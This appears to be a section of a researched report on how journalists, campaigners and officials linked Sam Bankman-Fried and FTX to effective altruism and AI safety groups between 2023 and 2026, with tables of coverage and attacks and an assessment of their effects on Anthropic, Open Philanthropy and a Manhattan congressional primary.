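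As reporters learned more about what had happened inside OpenAI, they relied less on effective altruism to explain it. In December The New York Times published a reconstruction based on interviews with more than 25 people, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. It focused on the people involved, describing arguments over who should fill empty board seats, a research paper in which Toner had praised Anthropic, and the directors' belief that Altman was trying to turn them against each other. It also covered the directors' shared concern that AI could become more intelligent than people, but it mentioned effective altruism only once, to describe Toner, and never mentioned FTX.

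### Warnings about AI

Stories about AI safety groups were only part of what the public read about AI risk. In 2023 many people encountered extinction risk in reports about the March open letter, the May statement, or the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google that May to speak about the danger. If those reports had regularly named Bankman-Fried, readers would have associated him with the idea of extinction risk as well as with the movement. None of the ten articles is mainly about one of these warnings, so they can't show how often such reports named him.

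Three reporters who named Bankman-Fried also covered the warnings about AI in the same article. The Washington Post reported that Mukobi sent Stanford students another email about AI safety after Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, signed the March letter, and that he heard students talking about the subject after Hinton left Google. It did not connect either event with FTX. Roose cited the May statement as a sign that fear of AI had spread well beyond a fringe, and mentioned Bankman-Fried only later, in a section on effective altruism.

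Politico cast doubt on the May statement by noting that some of the signatories were effective altruists and that Open Philanthropy had funded the organizers. The article used Moskovitz's money, rather than Bankman-Fried's, to raise the suspicion. But it had said near the start that Bankman-Fried made the movement famous, so readers who remembered this might have connected him to the statement themselves.

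This separation makes sense because a reporter can introduce Hinton as someone who helped invent the technology, without explaining effective altruism. Introducing Open Philanthropy requires saying what it believes and who funds it, which leads to the movement and then often to Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known member. If that is right, whether a story mentioned FTX depended mainly on whether the writer had to explain effective altruism, not on whether the writer took the danger seriously.

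The ten articles fit this explanation. Eight named effective altruism along with FTX or Bankman-Fried, one named only effective altruism, and one named none of the three.

| Date | Article | Type of story | FTX or Bankman-Fried named? | Effective altruism named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Huet | Culture and alleged abuse in the tech industry | Yes, as a hook | Yes |
| July 2023 | Anchorage Daily News | Campus AI safety groups and their donors | Yes, as a donor and a scandal | Yes |
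| July 2023 | Roose | Profile of Anthropic | Yes, as an investor | Yes |
| October 2023 | Politico | Funding and political influence | Yes, to identify the movement | Yes |
| November 2023 | The Philadelphia Inquirer | News of Altman's firing | No | No |
| November 2023 | Roberts | Commentary on the OpenAI crisis | Yes, as a parallel | Yes |
| November 2023 | Platformer | Analysis of the OpenAI crisis | Yes, as the cause of a bad reputation | Yes |
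| December 2023 | Honolulu Star-Advertiser | Investigation of the OpenAI crisis | No | Once |
| End of 2023 | *DC vs. Silicon Valley* | Culture and political influence | Yes, because of his initials | Yes |
| January 2024 | Fortune | Criticism of effective altruism | Yes, paired with OpenAI | Yes |

Only the Post and Roose mentioned Bankman-Fried to report where money for AI safety had come from. The other six articles mentioned him in connection with effective altruism. Those six mentions could damage an AI safety group only if readers thought of it as part of that movement.

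### Did reporters stop mentioning FTX?

The sample covers less than a year, so it can't show a steady decline. It also falls between Bankman-Fried's arrest in December 2022 and his sentencing in March 2024, when he was often in the news. Later, reporters would have had less reason to expect readers to recognize him, even if the reporters' own opinion of the movement hadn't improved.

When the Horizon fellowships were in the news again in 2025, the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* identified the nonprofit only by its link to the movement. Politico had relied on Bankman-Fried to explain effective altruism in 2023, but this headline writer seems to have assumed that readers would recognize the movement's name and presumably be suspicious of it. That may have been reasonable for a political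 audience in Washington, but most Americans still could not say what effective altruism was.

FTX reappeared in coverage of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when the company's shares began trading publicly and journalists calculated what the bankrupt exchange had lost by selling early. The connection had become a business story, in which Bankman-Fried appeared mainly as an investor who would have made a fortune. A reader might have concluded that he had been lucky or shrewd to choose Anthropic, a very different impression from the one Politico had given.

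To find out whether the association faded, researchers would need to count how many articles on AI safety mention FTX or effective altruism. They should begin with a fixed set of outlets and collect every article since December 2022 that discusses an AI safety organization or the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They should not use "FTX" or "effective altruism" as search terms, because that would leave out the articles that mention neither. The collection should include reports on the 2023 letter and statement, Hinton's warnings, and more recent warnings such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano's in November 2026.

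Two people would then independently sort each article by its main subject, such as the danger from AI, funding and influence, or company news. They would record whether it named FTX, whether it named effective altruism, and, to separate relevant mentions of FTX from incidental ones, whether the organization in the story had received FTX money.

If reporters named FTX in 30 percent of stories about funding and 10 percent of stories about the danger, the count would need about 60 articles of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the comparison for each year from 2023 to 2026 would take roughly 500 articles. The researchers should also record how often the same outlets named Bankman-Fried in stories on any subject, to tell whether journalists had stopped associating him with AI safety or had merely stopped writing about him.

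## How did critics in politics and industry use the connection, and how did AI safety organizations respond?

Opponents of AI regulation used Bankman-Fried's name mainly in election campaigns and partisan commentary. Federal officials also attacked effective altruism, but usually without mentioning him. Several AI safety organizations played down their links to effective altruism or changed their arguments, and none publicly cited FTX as the reason. There is no documented case in which the association decided a vote, a hire or a grant.

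### Bankman-Fried as a line of attack

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was already using the connection in June 2023, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the fear of AI as a cult and noted that its wealthy donors had until recently included Bankman-Fried. He also accused some AI executives of supporting regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Critics have repeated both charges since.

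According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), in November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few effective altruist donors, including Bankman-Fried, who had together spent more than $1 billion. As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited polls in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

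Many things besides donations could explain a gap between China and the United States. Bankman-Fried's share of the donations was also small, and his giving had ended three years earlier. The Future Fund's $30 million or so for AI safety is about 3 percent of $1 billion, not counting his Anthropic shares. Weiss-Blatt named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which were not the billionaires' main concern.

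The most deliberate use of Bankman-Fried's name came in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 with $100 million and backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm, according to Fortune (2025). Its first target was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman running for Congress who had written the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires AI companies to check their models for safety and publish the results.

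In its first ad, in December 2025, the group said that Bores was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" (quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*). The ad assumed that voters wanted AI to be safe, and used Bankman-Fried to suggest that Bores was the wrong person to make it so. It did not claim that AI was harmless.

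In March 2026 an affiliate, Think Big PAC, mailed voters a flyer claiming that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress". A CoinDesk story, *Sam Bankman Fried's past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*, used state filings to confirm that Bores had received more than $100,000 in support from Bankman-Fried's political network. But the filings covered earlier support, not the current race that the flyer was about. The story also reported that 196 members of Congress, more than a third, had received campaign support from Bankman-Fried or other FTX executives in the 2022 elections. Among state-level candidates in New York, however, Bores was one of only two whom Bankman-Fried's committee had helped.

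Leading the Future also attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with a contract from the federal immigration agency ICE, although one of the super PAC's own backers had co-founded Palantir. Josh Vlasto, who helped run the group, said the issue would be potent in a Democratic primary. "[W]e're going to run the campaign that's most effective," he said in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). He was talking about the Palantir ad, but the remark applies equally to the use of Bankman-Fried. Grigera Naón (2026), in *The Industry That Shared SBF’s Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name*, noted that Leading the Future shared leaders with Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, so political operatives who worked for crypto companies were now using Bankman-Fried, crypto's most famous criminal, against an opponent.

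By September 2026 critics were using the connection against Anthropic. On 17 September a group called the Innovation Council claimed in a post that Dario Amodei was copying "the exact same tactics used by Sam Bankman-Fried" to achieve a "regulatory monopoly", and reminded readers that Bankman-Fried had invested in the company. The next day the conservative site HotAir published a column by Strom (2026), *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, which embedded the post. Strom argued that Bankman-Fried had lobbied for crypto rules much as AI executives now lobbied for AI rules, and that largely the same people were involved. Bankman-Fried did invest in Anthropic, but many honest companies ask for regulation, so the similarity in lobbying is weak evidence of bad faith.

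Critics on the left also made the connection. On the same day as Strom's column, the philosopher Émile Torres, a former effective altruist, published *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Torres's first argument against the movement was that it had "produced" Bankman-Fried. Torres called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and feared that its stock market debut would bring the movement billions of dollars.

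### Attacks that left him out

Most statements by officials did not mention FTX. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means companies shape rules for their own benefit, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. In a podcast on 27 March 2026, Sacks said Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release new models or sell AI chips abroad. He acknowledged its motive might be ideological rather than commercial, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group.

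On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from doing business with it. In the order, he accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the full statement, which does not mention Bankman-Fried.

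In September, after Amodei and Sam Altman had issued loud warnings about AI, several officials attacked effective altruism at the same time. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that another effort by Trump's allies made Amodei the face of "doomerism".

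Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, gave two reasons for the campaign that were unrelated to fraud. The administration feared losing ground to China and feared that slower AI development would bring down stock prices, which AI companies had lifted. The movement was also an easy partisan target because about 70 percent of its members lean left.

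| Date | Speaker | Words | Target | Bankman-Fried named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sacks | "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" | Anthropic | No |
| November 2025 | Sacks | "Doomer Industrial Complex" | AI safety groups and donors | In the research he cited |
| December 2025 | Leading the Future | "groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" | Bores | Yes |
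| February 2026 | Hegseth | "defective altruism" | Anthropic | No |
| March 2026 | Think Big PAC | "Bankman-Fried's buddies" | Bores | Yes |
| September 2026 | Department of War | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Effective altruism | No |
| September 2026 | Innovation Council | "exact same tactics used by Sam Bankman-Fried" | Anthropic | Yes |

The campaigners may have chosen their words to suit their audience. Far more voters knew Bankman-Fried's name than knew what effective altruism was, and those who didn't know his name could still form a negative opinion of him from the words "convicted felon". Officials posting on social media, meanwhile, were addressing people who already followed the fight over AI.

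Philosophical critics' arguments did not depend on Bankman-Fried either. In an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Alice Crary argued that longtermism launders the reputation of AI companies by presenting the race to build human-level AI as humanity's most important charitable project. She thought the movement gave the industry a moral excuse to press ahead, which is nearly the reverse of Sacks's complaint that it was holding the industry back. Anthropic attracts both complaints because it builds advanced AI and also asks for rules.

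### Anthropic and the label

Anthropic mostly answered its critics on policy. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's October attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei published a list of those areas, including federal contracts and support for Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). After Hegseth's order, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) traced the dispute to the company's refusal to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

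Effective altruists disagreed about how to take Hegseth's attack. One commenter on the forum said they had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another warned that the movement had a public relations problem with half of the American political spectrum and was making the problem worse. A third pointed out that Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons on principle, only to using them before the technology was reliable.

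Anthropic's leaders had been distancing themselves from effective altruism for some time. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated, but she did not give FTX as her reason.

Critics had grounds for calling this evasive. Dario Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with one of its founders, Holden Karnofsky. Three of effective altruism's biggest donors, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, were early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic also has a trust that can, at least in theory, exercise significant control over the company. Its members at the time included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

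Still, Daniela Amodei's answer could be sincere. People can have friends in a movement and share many of its concerns without calling themselves members, and Anthropic, with thousands of employees and investors around the world, has grown well beyond the circle of acquaintances that founded it. The trustees' names were public, so Anthropic was not concealing these ties. But someone who read only the interview would probably have thought the ties were much weaker than they were.

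### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, only days after Sacks attacked the foundation in a post. His post can't have caused the change, because Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) dates the leadership's debate about a new name to February and the unveiling to a staff retreat in October. Politico's investigation of the foundation's Washington fellows had come out two years earlier, so the timing doesn't rule out its influence.

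The foundation gave several reasons for changing its name. It no longer worked almost entirely for Moskovitz and Tuna, people confused it with better-known organizations, and the word "open" referred to a practice of publishing notes on nearly every conversation with experts, which it had given up as it grew. The first reason is supported by its funding figures: it directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported over $300 million from outside donors, most of it for global health.

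Neither the story of the name nor the Coefficient Giving (2025) announcement mentions FTX or effective altruism. The omission is striking because the foundation had financed the movement for years, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy included "the effective altruism community" in a short list of what it had funded. Wealthy donors might well have been easier to recruit without the label. But the foundation was open about its interest in AI safety, and in the announcement it claimed credit for having "jumpstarted the field" in 2015.

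In the announcement, the foundation also justified that work without appealing to future generations. It argued that a company that advances AI collects the rewards quickly, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people, so competing companies will spend too little on safety. Economists make the same argument about pollution. Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, had already told Politico in 2023 that experts in universities and civil society, as well as people building AI, now recognized the danger.

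### New messengers

Advocates of regulation also chose politicians to represent them publicly. Public First, a network of super PACs founded by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, pledged $50 million to support candidates of both parties who wanted AI regulation, according to NOTUS. This made the cause look less like a philosophers' project, but much of the money still came from Anthropic and its staff. The company gave $20 million to a nonprofit affiliated with Public First, and its executives and employees supplied much of the $3.4 million that one of the super PACs raised in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

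Some people who fear AI wanted a more complete break from effective altruism. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) called for "humanists" to take over from the movement, arguing that it had grown too close to AI companies and was too willing to hand the future to machines. Bankman-Fried had helped to create one of the movement's financial ties to the industry, but by November 2026 Anthropic was a far bigger reason for concern than FTX.

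In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation in the conservative Stanford Review, Wang (2026) described the political committees, foundations and advocacy groups as parts of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Many of these groups do share donors and staff, and readers are entitled to know that. These ties do not by themselves show a plot, since groups that agree often work together and take money from the same people. The industry had its own network. By April 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, and all $25 million that the main committee raised in the first quarter came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

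### Did the association change any outcome?

The Manhattan primary is the most likely case, because voters there certainly heard about Bankman-Fried and Bores lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centers, so the result was hardly a vote against regulating AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation. Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin had an interest in that explanation, but the super PAC didn't claim credit for the defeat.

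Several groups spent money on the race, which makes the effect of one message impossible to isolate. White, who tracks campaign spending by crypto and AI groups in a newsletter, counted $6.3 million from Think Big against Bores, $3.5 million from another AI committee supporting him, and $7.6 million in outside spending for Lasher. The first attack ad, apparently the one that named Bankman-Fried, had cost nearly $120,000 to air by January, and the group then spent $326,000 on the Palantir ad, according to City & State (2026).

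Hegseth's order damaged Anthropic, and he justified it partly by attacking effective altruism, but it followed months of failed contract talks. According to Fortune (2026), Michael traced the quarrel to January, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Anthropic's AI in the raid that captured Venezuela's president. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that Michael also objected to the values Anthropic trains into its models, which he said "pollute" the supply chain.

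There were also commercial and partisan motives for the order. Michael had a multimillion-dollar stake in one of Anthropic's competitors, according to Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026), and Anthropic had annoyed the White House by hiring people who had advised President Biden on AI. Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the order a "power play". Benzinga reported that a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked it a month later as likely unlawful and potentially retaliatory. Dislike of effective altruism may have made the order harsher, but FTX played no visible part in it.

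According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with AI companies on 29 September, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The September campaign cannot be credited with this policy, because the administration had held that preference long before it began posting about effective altruism. Earlier in the year it had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia campaigned against the AI industry's political money and won his race for the state Senate.

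The clearest dispute over a grant also involved a donor other than FTX. In 2023, some members of Congress worried about Open Philanthropy's ties to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. At the end of the year, RAND was still being considered for a federal AI safety research grant, according to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*.
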